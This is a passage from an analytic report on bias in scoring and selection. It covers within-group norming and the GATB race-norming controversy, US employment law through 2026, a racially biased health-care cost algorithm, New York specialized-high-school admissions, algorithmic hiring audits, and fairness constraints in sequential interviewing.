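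### Corrections, within-group ranks and floors

Within-group ranking replaces each score with a percentile among the candidate's own group, and the selector takes the candidates with the highest percentiles. In the ten-candidate pool of the first section, the affected group has four members. Its best two are at percentiles 87.5 and 62.5, the midpoints of the group's top and second quarters. The best three of the six other candidates are at 91.7, 75 and 58.3. The four highest percentiles belong to candidates 2, 1, 4 and 3, who are the best four. The selector doesn't need to know the bias factor or decide whether to round 1.6 places up or down.

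In a large pool, within-group ranking and a proportional floor select the same people whenever the affected group would otherwise get less than its share, because both take the same top fraction of each group. They differ when the affected group would get more than its share. In section 6, the noisier group won 73 of 100 places on raw scores. A floor of 50 places for that group would change nothing, but within-group ranking would cut its places to 50.

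Only score correction can remove the part of a gap that comes from bias and leave the rest. In section 7's power-law example, where the gap was partly real, dividing the lower-scoring group's scores by the bias factor of two thirds would produce the best selection. Within-group ranking and a proportional floor would both give that group too many places, because they treat the whole gap as bias.

The right factor is hard to find. An employer that estimates it from past hires has to assume that the groups are equally good, and if they are, a proportional floor already gives the best selection, so the estimate only adds error. With 10 affected hires out of 50, chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.70 (section 7). If the true factor is 0.5 and the employer corrects by either of those figures, it loses a little over 1 per cent of the value. That is much better than making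 no correction, but worse than a floor. Correction is useful mainly when separate evidence, such as an experiment with matched applications, shows how large the bias is.

Evaluators can also differ in their bias, so that a candidate's score depends on who read the application. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, includes work on bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons, in which an evaluator only has to say which of two candidates is better. A method of this kind can start from the Bradley–Terry model, where the log-odds that an evaluator prefers candidate i to candidate j equal the difference in their quality, q. If i belongs to the affected group and j does not, the analyst also subtracts a deduction d that is specific to evaluator e:

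$$\log\frac{P_e(i\text{ over }j)}{1-P_e(i\text{ over }j)}=q_i-q_j-d_e$$

A program searches for the qualities and deductions that make the observed choices most likely, then ranks the candidates by estimated quality.

Suppose one evaluator prefers the affected candidate half the time and another does so only 27 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 0 and −1, so the second evaluator's deduction is larger by 1. The two candidates could be equally good, with deductions of 0 and 1, or the affected candidate could be better by 0.5, with deductions of 0.5 and 1.5. Both cases produce the same percentages. The analyst can therefore use comparisons to correct for one evaluator being harsher than another, but removing a bias that all the evaluators share requires a further assumption, such as that one of them is unbiased.

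### Percentile scores by racial group

State job offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supported these offices. According to Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the agency had concluded by 1980 that the test predicted performance in nearly all jobs and that wider use would raise national productivity.

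However, Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants on the GATB, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. After a 1971 Supreme Court decision, an employer whose test screened out a much larger share of minority applicants than white applicants could face a discrimination claim unless it showed that the test was related to the job. The Employment Service feared that most employers would avoid the GATB for this reason.

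It therefore produced tables that converted raw scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and other. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989) gives an example from one of the five job families for which the offices scored the test. A Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 were both at the 70th percentile of their groups, so they had the same priority for referral. In Gottfredson's example, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

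Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group, and could easily assume that two people with the same percentile had done equally well. Nobody told the applicants that the percentiles came from separate groups, which the National Academies' committee called "deceptive".

The percentiles also came from national samples of workers. Applicants for a particular job could differ from those samples, so the system did not guarantee proportional shares. When the committee applied the percentiles to workers in 72 jobs, with a cutoff that half the nonminority workers passed, the median pass rate for minority workers was 55 per cent. A proportional floor avoids this problem because it uses the group's share of the actual applicants.

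The Justice Department considered the system reverse discrimination and threatened to sue. In 1986 the Employment Service agreed not to expand it until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the test and the scoring.

### How well the test predicted performance

The committee estimated the average correlation between GATB scores and job performance at 0.3, after statistical corrections. Test scores therefore accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in performance. For most jobs the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4.

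The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* compared 6,290 Black and 11,923 nonminority workers in 72 studies. The average uncorrected correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less, so in those jobs the test was almost useless for predicting which of them would do well.

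Even so, the scores did not generally underpredict Black workers' performance. The committee fitted one prediction equation to both groups in each study and compared it with an equation for Black workers alone. In the median study, the joint equation overpredicted Black workers' ratings by 0.05 standard deviations for low scorers, 0.13 for average scorers and 0.18 for high scorers. Gottfredson attributes most of this overprediction to noise in the test, which can produce it without measurement bias (section 7).

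Most of the performance data were supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. In a review that the committee cites, white raters on average rated white workers higher than Black workers, and Black raters did the opposite. A second review found racial gaps of almost the same size in ratings and in objective measures such as output and absences, so bias in ratings is unlikely to explain the whole gap in ratings. The committee still advised caution, and the evidence that the test was free of bias is no more reliable than the ratings it is based on.

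### Good workers who fail the test

The committee recommended adjusting minority scores anyway. It argued that an imprecise test rejects many people who would have done the job well, and that these errors affect the lower-scoring group more. To illustrate, it divided 91 white and 45 Black carpenters by test result and supervisor's rating, using arbitrary cutoffs. In the last two columns below, Gottfredson simulates raising Black carpenters' scores until good workers of both races have about the same chance of passing.

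| Rated performance | White, passed | White, failed | Black, passed | Black, failed | Black, passed after adjustment | Black, failed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Poor | 9 | 11 | 5 | 24 | 17 | 12 |

Without an adjustment, half of the good Black carpenters failed the test, compared with 15 per cent of the good white carpenters. Among poor performers, 17 per cent of the Black carpenters passed, compared with 45 per cent of the white carpenters.

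The general argument assumes that a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. If the groups' average scores differ by m standard deviations and the correlation between score and performance is r, their average performance differs by only rm. Among people who perform equally well, the lower-scoring group then averages

$$(1-r^2)\,m$$

less on the test. With r = 0.3 and m = 1, the groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in performance, but equally good workers differ by 0.91 in their scores. Suppose the cutoff passes a fifth of the majority group. Of the majority workers whose performance is exactly average for their group, 19 per cent pass. Of the minority workers who perform just as well, 3 per cent do.

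This can happen even when the test is unbiased. The test may measure one skill equally accurately in everyone but miss patience and experience, which also matter for the job and are equal across the groups. Among workers who perform equally well, minority workers then have, on average, less of the tested skill and more of the other qualities. Random error can also make good workers from the lower-scoring group fail the test more often, because a larger share of them are only just above the standard for good work.

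The committee's argument for adjusting scores differs from the argument for correcting measurement bias. Under measurement bias, a floor can raise the total value of the people selected (section 4). In the committee's model, two people with the same score have the same expected performance, so ranking by raw scores is already best for the employer. Adjusting the scores lowers average performance, but the committee defended it as fairer to good minority workers, with little loss of performance.

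### The cost of each referral rule

The committee compared ranking by raw scores with two kinds of adjustment. Within-group scoring removes the whole average gap, while "performance-based" scoring adds (1 − r²)m to each minority score. For its figures, the committee assumed that 30 per cent of applicants belong to the minority and that the groups' average scores differ by 0.9 of the majority's standard deviation. In its first scenario, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, and in its second, scores overpredict minority performance, as they did in the 72 studies.

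| Referral rule | Correlation with performance, equal prediction | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with performance, overprediction | Minority applicants referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.22 | 4% | 0.23 | 3% |
| Within-group | 0.20 | 20% | 0.18 | 18% |
| Performance-based | 0.20 | 19% | 0.19 | 16% |

The referral rates apply when offices refer 20 per cent of majority applicants. The committee also considered the older practice of referring people at random from everyone above a minimum score. In the first scenario, random referral cut the correlation to 0.13 or less, depending on the minimum, so an employer that wanted both good workers and more minority workers would do better with adjusted scores.

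The drop in correlation lowers the expected performance of the applicants an office refers. If the office refers the top fifth of all applicants by raw score in the first scenario, those applicants perform on average 0.30 standard deviations better than a random group. Within-group scoring reduces this gain to 0.28. In the second scenario, it reduces the gain from 0.33 to 0.26, if performance is equally spread in both groups. If the office refers only one applicant in 20, within-group scoring reduces the gain by 0.03 standard deviations in the first scenario and 0.10 in the second.

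The committee concluded that raw scores had an adverse effect on minority applicants "out of all proportion to the gains in expected job performance". This conclusion is easy to accept for the first scenario, where the adjustment gives up about 7 per cent of the benefit of testing, but harder for the second, where it gives up more than a fifth. The committee said that the choice of scenario matters when there are many applicants for each job.

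It also proposed a compromise in which an office would refer everyone who qualified on either raw or adjusted scores. In its example, an employer with two openings asks to see four of ten applicants. Using raw scores, the office would refer three white applicants and one Black applicant. Using within-group scores, it would refer one white applicant and three Black applicants. Under the combined rule, it refers all six people who appear on either list, so nobody loses a referral. The employer then decides whom to hire, as with the NFL's extra interviews, and white applicants face more competition.

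### Gottfredson's objections

Gottfredson argues that the committee chose the comparison that suited its conclusion. Read by column, the carpenter table shows that half of the white carpenters who failed the test were good workers, but only a quarter of the Black carpenters who failed were. Of those who passed, 13 per cent of the white carpenters and 38 per cent of the Black carpenters performed poorly. By this comparison, the unadjusted test already favours Black applicants. The committee did report these percentages, but Gottfredson is right that we cannot use statistics to decide which comparison matters more.

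She also objects that the committee paid too little attention to the poor performers whom an adjustment lets in. In her simulation, six more good Black carpenters pass, but so do 12 more poor performers, who bring the share of poor performers among the Black carpenters who pass to 55 per cent. This is a serious drawback, but the simulation somewhat overstates it because the total number who pass rises from 82 to 100. With a fixed number of jobs, the employer would also turn away some low-scoring white carpenters, some of whom would have been poor performers. Only 13 Black carpenters passed before the adjustment, which is also too few to give reliable rates.

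Another objection is that the adjustment doesn't go to the people the test harms. Low scorers of every race are more likely to be wrongly rejected, but the adjustment raises every Black and Hispanic applicant's score and no one else's. When an office refers applicants in order from the highest score down, the minority applicants who gain most are those who already scored fairly high. Gottfredson adds that the committee gave no weight to the higher-scoring white and Asian applicants who lose their places.

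The dispute over lost productivity was partly about the test's validity. Gottfredson cites later work that found the committee had greatly understated it. If the correlation within each group were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the loss from within-group scoring in the first scenario would double, from 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations. The benefit of testing would also double, so the adjustment would still give up the same 7 per cent of that benefit. Higher validity therefore strengthens the case for using the test more than the case against adjusting its scores.

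The Employment Service had accepted from the start that adjusted scores would sacrifice some productivity. It reasoned that employers would otherwise drop the test and balance their workforces by methods that sacrificed more. Within-group scoring picks the highest scorers in each group, so it loses the least predicted performance of any method that equalizes selection rates.

### The ban and the search for substitutes

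The committee's argument briefly influenced policy. According to Gottfredson, staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, threatened to sue several large companies unless they adjusted their test scores by race. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When this became public, the sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that it would lead to quotas, agreed to ban adjusting scores by race.

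The Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it unlawful to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The wording makes no exception for measurement bias. An employer that proved its test understated women's ability by ten points could replace the test, but as written, the law would not let it add ten points to women's scores.

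Some psychologists then turned to *banding*, which treats scores as tied unless the difference between them is statistically significant. The width of the band depends on the test's reliability. For a reliability of 0.88 and the usual 5 per cent significance level, it is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{1-0.88}=0.96$$

standard deviations. On the test in Gottfredson's example, that is almost the whole average difference between Black and white test takers (0.97). An employer that hires minority candidates first within the band, and moves the band down whenever it hires the top scorer, can come close to equal selection rates.

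Gottfredson objects that the higher scorer in a band is still more likely to be the better worker. The shrinkage formula in section 6 supports her. Two members of the same group at opposite ends of this band differ by an expected 0.84 standard deviations in what the test measures. Banding can still be a reasonable way to break near-ties, but this band also includes much larger differences.

### US law in late 2026

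The prohibition on score adjustment is still law, and only Congress can repeal it. It bans within-group percentiles for employment tests, and it bans floors that an employer fills by using a lower cutoff for one group. The more recent changes concern preferences and disparate impact, in which a practice treats everyone alike but excludes one group more often.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, does not require employers to correct a racial or sexual imbalance through preferences. In *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed voluntary affirmative action plans under limited conditions. On 29 June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on such plans. The EEOC (2026) said the guidelines conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions.

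Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the rescission does not overturn *Weber* or *Johnson*. A private employer with a racial or sex-based floor therefore still has some supporting precedent, but it faces a hostile regulator and a real risk of losing in court.

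Disparate-impact claims have three steps under the 1991 Act. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, interprets these steps very narrowly. It treats unequal results as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and presumes that aptitude tests are job-related. It concludes that the government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unlawful because they push employers towards race-based decisions. It also calls racial quotas unconstitutional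 in themselves.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. It leaves Title VII unchanged and does not end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management has removed the 1978 guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, which is now under review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

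An employer that suspects its test of bias can still improve the test for everyone, and Gottfredson recommends adding measures such as personality traits where they predict performance. But discarding a test after seeing the results can be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded a fire department promotion exam after white candidates outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

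Unlike US law, Article 16(4) of India's constitution allows the state to reserve public posts for "backward" classes that it considers inadequately represented. In national recruitment by open competition, the central government reserves 15 per cent of posts for Scheduled Castes, 7.5 per cent for Scheduled Tribes and 27 per cent for Other Backward Classes, and it can apply lower cutoffs to these posts. The reservations are stronger than floors because a Scheduled Caste candidate who wins an open post under the general standard does not count towards the 15 per cent. If five do so in a recruitment of 100, the group can get 20 posts, whereas a 15 per cent floor would guarantee only 15.

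## Evidence from health care, school admission and automated hiring

Calculating how much value a real ranking loses requires a measure of true value that is separate from the scores. Researchers have come closest to this in health care, where medical records show how ill patients were after an algorithm had ranked them. A study of New York's selective high schools relies on assumptions about students' true ability. A study of automated hiring covers four million applications but has no measure of true value.

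### Ranking patients by cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients whose algorithm scores were above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

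A patient's true value here is the benefit they would get from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but the algorithm predicted medical costs rather than sickness. It predicted each year's costs from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as poor transport, competing demands from work and children, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. A sick patient who gets less care costs less, so the algorithm gives them a lower score. Checking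 the scores against later costs would have found almost nothing wrong, because the costs contained the same bias (section 7).

The researchers measured health separately by counting each patient's active chronic conditions from the diagnoses in medical records. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so the count of conditions may understate illness among people who get less care.

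The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. When they trained new algorithms on different targets, the Black share rose much less. The table shows who was in the top 3 per cent under each algorithm. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

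| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

The exchange always replaced white patients with Black ones. A ranking by predicted health also moves up sick white patients whom the cost ranking missed, which probably explains part of the difference between 46.5 and 26.7 per cent.

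If chronic conditions measure true value, the table implies that ranking by total costs loses 29 per cent of the value that ranking by predicted conditions would have captured, because it reaches 10.5 per cent of all conditions instead of 14.8 per cent. Both rankings rely on predictions, so the loss relative to a perfect ranking would be larger.

But most of that 29 per cent cannot come from the racial gap. By the hospital's averages, patients in the top 3 per cent have about 4.5 conditions each under the cost ranking and 6.3 under the health ranking. The health ranking gives Black patients only 12.6 more places in every 100. Those places could explain the whole difference only if each replacement of a white patient with a Black one added about 15 conditions. The cost ranking must therefore also choose many of the wrong patients within each race.

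The loss also depends on the programme's purpose. If the aim were to reach the most expensive patients, ranking by chronic conditions would lose 27 per cent.

### Changing the target instead of adding a floor

A proportional floor would not have helped the Black patients in this hospital, because they made up 12 per cent of the sample and already had 17.7 per cent of the places above the threshold. Black patients had greater need, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the bias hid part of this difference. The usual worry about floors is the opposite, that the group they protect has lower true value.

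A higher floor could have helped, but the hospital would have had to measure how sick each group was in order to set it correctly. With that information, it could rank patients by health directly. Even with a floor, the hospital would still have ranked patients by cost within each race, where most of the loss arose.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to retrain the algorithm to predict an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758, and the new version still did not use race.

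Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, but 29.2 per cent in a simulation that filled the same number of places at the hospital by predicted chronic conditions. The enrolled patients had 3.3 per cent of all chronic conditions, and the simulated group had 7.6 per cent. Part of the difference may reflect eligibility rules and other practical constraints that the simulation left out.

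After the study appeared, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth Group to either show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal research agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in health care algorithms.

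Later research supports the change of target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* examines whether the data on Black and white high-risk patients differ in ways that matter for a learning algorithm. The groups differed significantly when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) rejects the hypothesis that reducing the algorithm's disparate impact must make it less accurate.

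A health system that has only cost data can still improve its ranking by leaving out some predictors. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two algorithms to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used 150 predictors, and the other left out past costs and demographic details and used 128. At every programme size, the smaller algorithm found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it also selected more Black patients.

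Including past cost improves the prediction of cost. But if two patients are equally ill today and one has cost much less in the past, the difference may only reflect that patient's trouble getting care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of models, leaving out a predictor improves the estimate of the true outcome if, with the other predictors held fixed, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs. This condition is hard to check in practice because the correlation with the true outcome is usually unknown.

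Chronic conditions are themselves an imperfect measure of true value, because the sickest patients may not be the ones a programme can help most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* followed patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Choosing patients by predicted benefit led to fewer acute care visits than choosing them by predicted risk. The risk ranking tended to pick people with several established conditions, while the benefit ranking picked more people with new diagnoses or insurance problems, when timely help could still protect them. The 29 per cent loss above might therefore be quite different if someone measured benefit directly.

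### New York's specialized high schools

State law requires New York City's eight specialized high schools to admit students by their score on a single exam. *To Diversify New York City's Specialized High Schools, Fix the K-8 Pipeline*, an opinion piece from the think tank FREOPP, reports that the law replaced interviews and recommendation letters, which critics thought favoured wealthy families. About 29,000 students take the exam each year and 5,000 get in, half of them from 5 per cent of the city's middle schools.

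In *Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions*, Faenza, Gupta and colleagues (2020) analyzed the scores for 2016–17. The city classifies some students as disadvantaged, mainly by family income and middle school. Dividing these students' scores by a bias factor of 0.88 made them closely match other students' scores. Adding 49 points to each score also produced a close match, so these data do not show whether the gap is proportional or a fixed number of points.

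The study has no separate measure of ability. It assumes that both groups have the same distribution of true potential, treats the whole gap in scores as bias, and uses the corrected scores as true values. Faenza and colleagues defend this by citing research that attributes such gaps to disadvantage rather than innate ability. However, a school's latent utility depends on what students will achieve there, and students who were poorly taught may arrive with real gaps in preparation.

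Under this assumption, the effect on individual students is large. The researchers fitted a power law to the scores of students good enough to compete for a place, 32 per cent of whom were disadvantaged, and found a tail exponent of 8.9. In their model all students agree on which schools are best, so a student's rank determines their school. The next table gives the model's results for the fitted values. A rank of 10 per cent means that a tenth of these students rank higher.

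| Rank by true potential | Rank by score if disadvantaged | Rank by score if not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 24% | 8% |
| 33% | 79% | 26% |
| 60% | 87% | 47% |
| 90% | 97% | 71% |

Among students who could compete for a place, disadvantaged students in the middle lose the most. These competitors are well above average among everyone who takes the exam. A disadvantaged student who belongs a third of the way down the ranking falls by 46 percentage points, because so many students have similar scores that a modest markdown puts more than 2,000 of them ahead. The very best students score far enough above the others to keep most of their advantage, and the weakest have little further to fall.

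The schools lose almost none of the possible true value. By the power-law formula in section 2, a selective school loses 0.9 per cent of it, even though disadvantaged students get 13 per cent of the places instead of 32. If the gap were real, the school would lose 1.1 per cent by using a proportional floor. Exam points have no natural zero, so neither percentage means much on its own, but both losses are clearly small for the school. Faenza and colleagues conclude that schools have little incentive to correct the bias themselves.

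They therefore propose that the city fund vouchers for tutoring or test preparation before the exam. In the model, a voucher lets a student score at their true potential. If the aim is to reduce either the largest or the total fall in rank, the vouchers should go to disadvantaged students in the middle of the performance range. Scholarships, by contrast, commonly go to top performers.

The researchers tested the advice in a simulation with the students' real scores and school preferences. With enough vouchers for a tenth of the disadvantaged students, the best recipients were those with corrected scores between 527 and 543, or raw scores of about 465 to 479. The model's formula had predicted corrected scores of 527 to 547. When the researchers modeled the bias as a fixed deduction instead of scaling, the best range changed only slightly, to 529 to 544. The recommendation is therefore fairly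 robust to the shape of the bias, but it depends on the assumptions that the gap is entirely bias and that vouchers remove it.

Targeting vouchers at the middle has two drawbacks. Some disadvantaged students just above the voucher range end up at worse schools because voucher recipients overtake them. A strong student might also score badly on purpose to qualify for a voucher. In the model, a lottery removes this incentive if it gives better odds to students whom the bias would push down further, provided there are not too many vouchers. In the simulation with real preferences, a few students could still have gained by underperforming.

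Tutoring has an advantage over a floor when nobody knows how much of the gap is real. If poor preparation lowers only exam scores, tutoring corrects the scores. If it also harms later schoolwork, good tutoring can improve that work too, while a floor would admit the student still unprepared. Coaching that teaches only exam technique would not have this advantage.

### One hiring vendor and 156 employers

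*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained an algorithm to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The algorithm recommended about 58 per cent of applicants for a typical position, and employers were likely to reject the rest without further review.

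The algorithms therefore use resemblance to current employees as a stand-in for true value, so they could reproduce any bias in how the employer chose those people. The company tried to remove group differences from each algorithm before using it, but differences still appeared among real applicants.

| Group | Applications recommended | Positions examined | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
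| White | 58.3% | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 10.6% |

A position has adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate fails the four-fifths rule (section 6) and the difference is statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions. Across all applications, the Black selection rate was 90 per cent of the white rate, which passes the four-fifths test. Pooling hides larger gaps at some positions, and more than a quarter of applications from Black candidates were for positions with adverse impact on them. In architecture and engineering, the Black selection rate was 65 per cent of the rate for the group selected most often.

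The direction of the gap varied, and in about four positions white applicants had a significantly lower selection rate. If bias caused those gaps, applying the same correction in favour of Black applicants at every employer would have made selection for those positions worse. Only 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, so the true number of affected positions could be higher.

The vendor's algorithms also tended to reject the same people. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. Applicants' game results stay on file for 330 days, and 42 of the algorithms served more than one employer. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, repeated rejections were about as common as chance predicts. When employers share a vendor and one wrongly rejects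 a good candidate, the others' scores are more likely to repeat the error.

### Changing the identity on a résumé

Audits with matched applications can show whether a scoring system itself treats groups differently. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 100 basic résumés for five jobs, then made nine altered versions with signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. A fine-tuned language model converted each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranked candidates by how closely the two lists matched.

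The altered signals changed scores very little. Changes in the average score, the shortlist and how often qualified candidates got through were all within the audit's tolerance. A few results for the stability and quality of the ranking were borderline, but one of these was for the neutral résumés, so the added signals cannot have caused it. All but one of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, and the test did not cover race. The audit tested only one ranking system, so its result isn't evidence about others. Yashwant and colleagues cite earlier audits in which names that signalled race or sex changed language models' hiring decisions.

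In this kind of audit, a language model asked to change only a candidate's age or sex may also make the candidate sound more or less qualified. Older audits with handwritten résumés avoided this problem. The researchers tried to prevent it by fixing the qualifications first and adding the identity signals in a separate step.

### From a gap to a loss

Selection rates alone are not enough to work out how much value an employer loses. Suppose an employer recommends half of a pool in which a fifth of applicants are Black and the rest white, and the Black selection rate is 65 per cent of the white one. If bias causes the whole gap, the scores have no other error and true value is uniform between 0 and 1, the employer loses about 0.8 per cent of the possible value. If the gap reflects a real difference between the groups and the scores are accurate, the employer loses nothing, and a proportional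 floor would reduce the value of the selection. If the groups are equally good but the games do not predict performance at all, the employer again loses nothing from the gap, because the people it rejects are as good on average as those it recommends. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how well the games predict performance, so their data are consistent with all three cases.

With the overall rates of 52.5 and 58.3 per cent, the loss in the first case would be under 0.1 per cent. Thousands of rejected applicants can therefore have a serious complaint even if employers lose almost no value by rejecting them. An employer with performance records could use the outcome test to look for bias in each position, within the limits described in section 7.

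Swapping names on a résumé measures bias more directly, because any average change in score is bias. But the selector's loss also depends on who is near the cutoff and how good their replacements are. In the ten-candidate pool of section 1, bias took 24 points from candidate 1, who still got in, and 22 from candidate 3, who did not. An audit of these two would measure an average markdown of 23 points, but the selector lost 20 points, all from rejecting candidate 3. No average of score changes could show that loss. If changing the name raises some candidates' scores and lowers others' equally, the average change is zero, but different people may get the job.

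An employer that misjudges the direction of the bias may choose a remedy that does nothing or increases the loss. Suppose two groups are equally large and equally good, and true value follows a power law with θ = 2. The employer's scores understate the second group, with a bias factor of 0.8, but the employer believes they understate the first. The first group then gets 61 per cent of the places, and the ranking loses 0.6 per cent of the value. A proportional floor for the first group changes nothing, because that group already has more than half of the places. If the employer instead raises the first group's scores by a quarter to correct the imagined bias, the group's share rises to 71 per cent and the loss to 2.3 per cent.

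Floors for both groups would recover the whole 0.6 per cent. The employer would not need to know which group the scores understate, but it would still need to know that the groups were equally good.

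## Sequential search, competing institutions and long-run effects

In the basic model, one selector scores everyone in a fixed pool and chooses once. Many employers instead interview people one at a time, compete with other employers and hire again the next year. Candidates can also change how hard they prepare. These differences affect how much value bias destroys and how much a floor recovers.

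### Interviewing candidates one at a time

When interviews are expensive, an employer has to decide whom to interview and when to stop. Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025), in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, study an employer that knows in advance only how likely each candidate is to get each score, and pays to interview a candidate and learn the actual score v. Without any fairness rule, the best policy gives each candidate an index σ that solves

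$$\text{average of }\max(v-\sigma,\,0)=\text{interview cost}$$

The employer interviews people in order of their indices. If it has k places, it stops once its k-th best score so far exceeds every remaining index.

Suppose an interview costs 3 and a candidate is equally likely to score 40 or 20. The index is 34, because an even chance of gaining 6 just covers the cost. With a bias factor of 0.7, the possible scores become 28 and 14 and the index falls to 22. The index falls by 35 per cent while the scores fall by 30 per cent, because the interview costs as much as before. Affected candidates therefore get fewer interviews as well as lower scores.

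When interviews are costly, bias can also change the order within the affected group. Suppose one member is equally likely to be worth 50 or 0 and costs 6 to interview, while another is equally likely to be worth 44 or 0 and costs 4. Their indices are 38 and 36 without bias, but 13 and 14 if bias halves their scores. This reverses their order, and a proportional floor would not restore it.

Aminian and colleagues add a parity constraint, which requires the employer to hire equal numbers from two groups on average over many searches. This is looser than a floor that applies to every search, because any single search can depart from equality. The best policy adds a fixed number of points to every score in one group, subtracts the same number from every score in the other, and breaks ties partly at random. This leaves the order within each group unchanged.

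Under parity in interviews, the policy adjusts interview costs instead of scores, which can change the order in which candidates from the same group are interviewed. Suppose one candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 100, another has a 50 per cent chance of being worth 80, and both are otherwise worth nothing. If each interview costs 3, their indices are 70 and 74. If the policy treats each interview as costing 2, the indices become 80 and 76, and the candidate with the 10 per cent chance is interviewed first instead of second.

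Aminian and colleagues simulated 60 candidates, half of them affected by the bias, with the same distribution of true quality in both groups and interview costs between 3 and 6. They measured the total value of the people hired, minus interview costs, in two ways, one of which used the biased scores. By that measure, requiring parity in hiring reduced the total by less than 6 per cent at a bias factor of 0.7. Without this requirement, an employer with 20 places would have hired about ten more unaffected candidates than affected ones.

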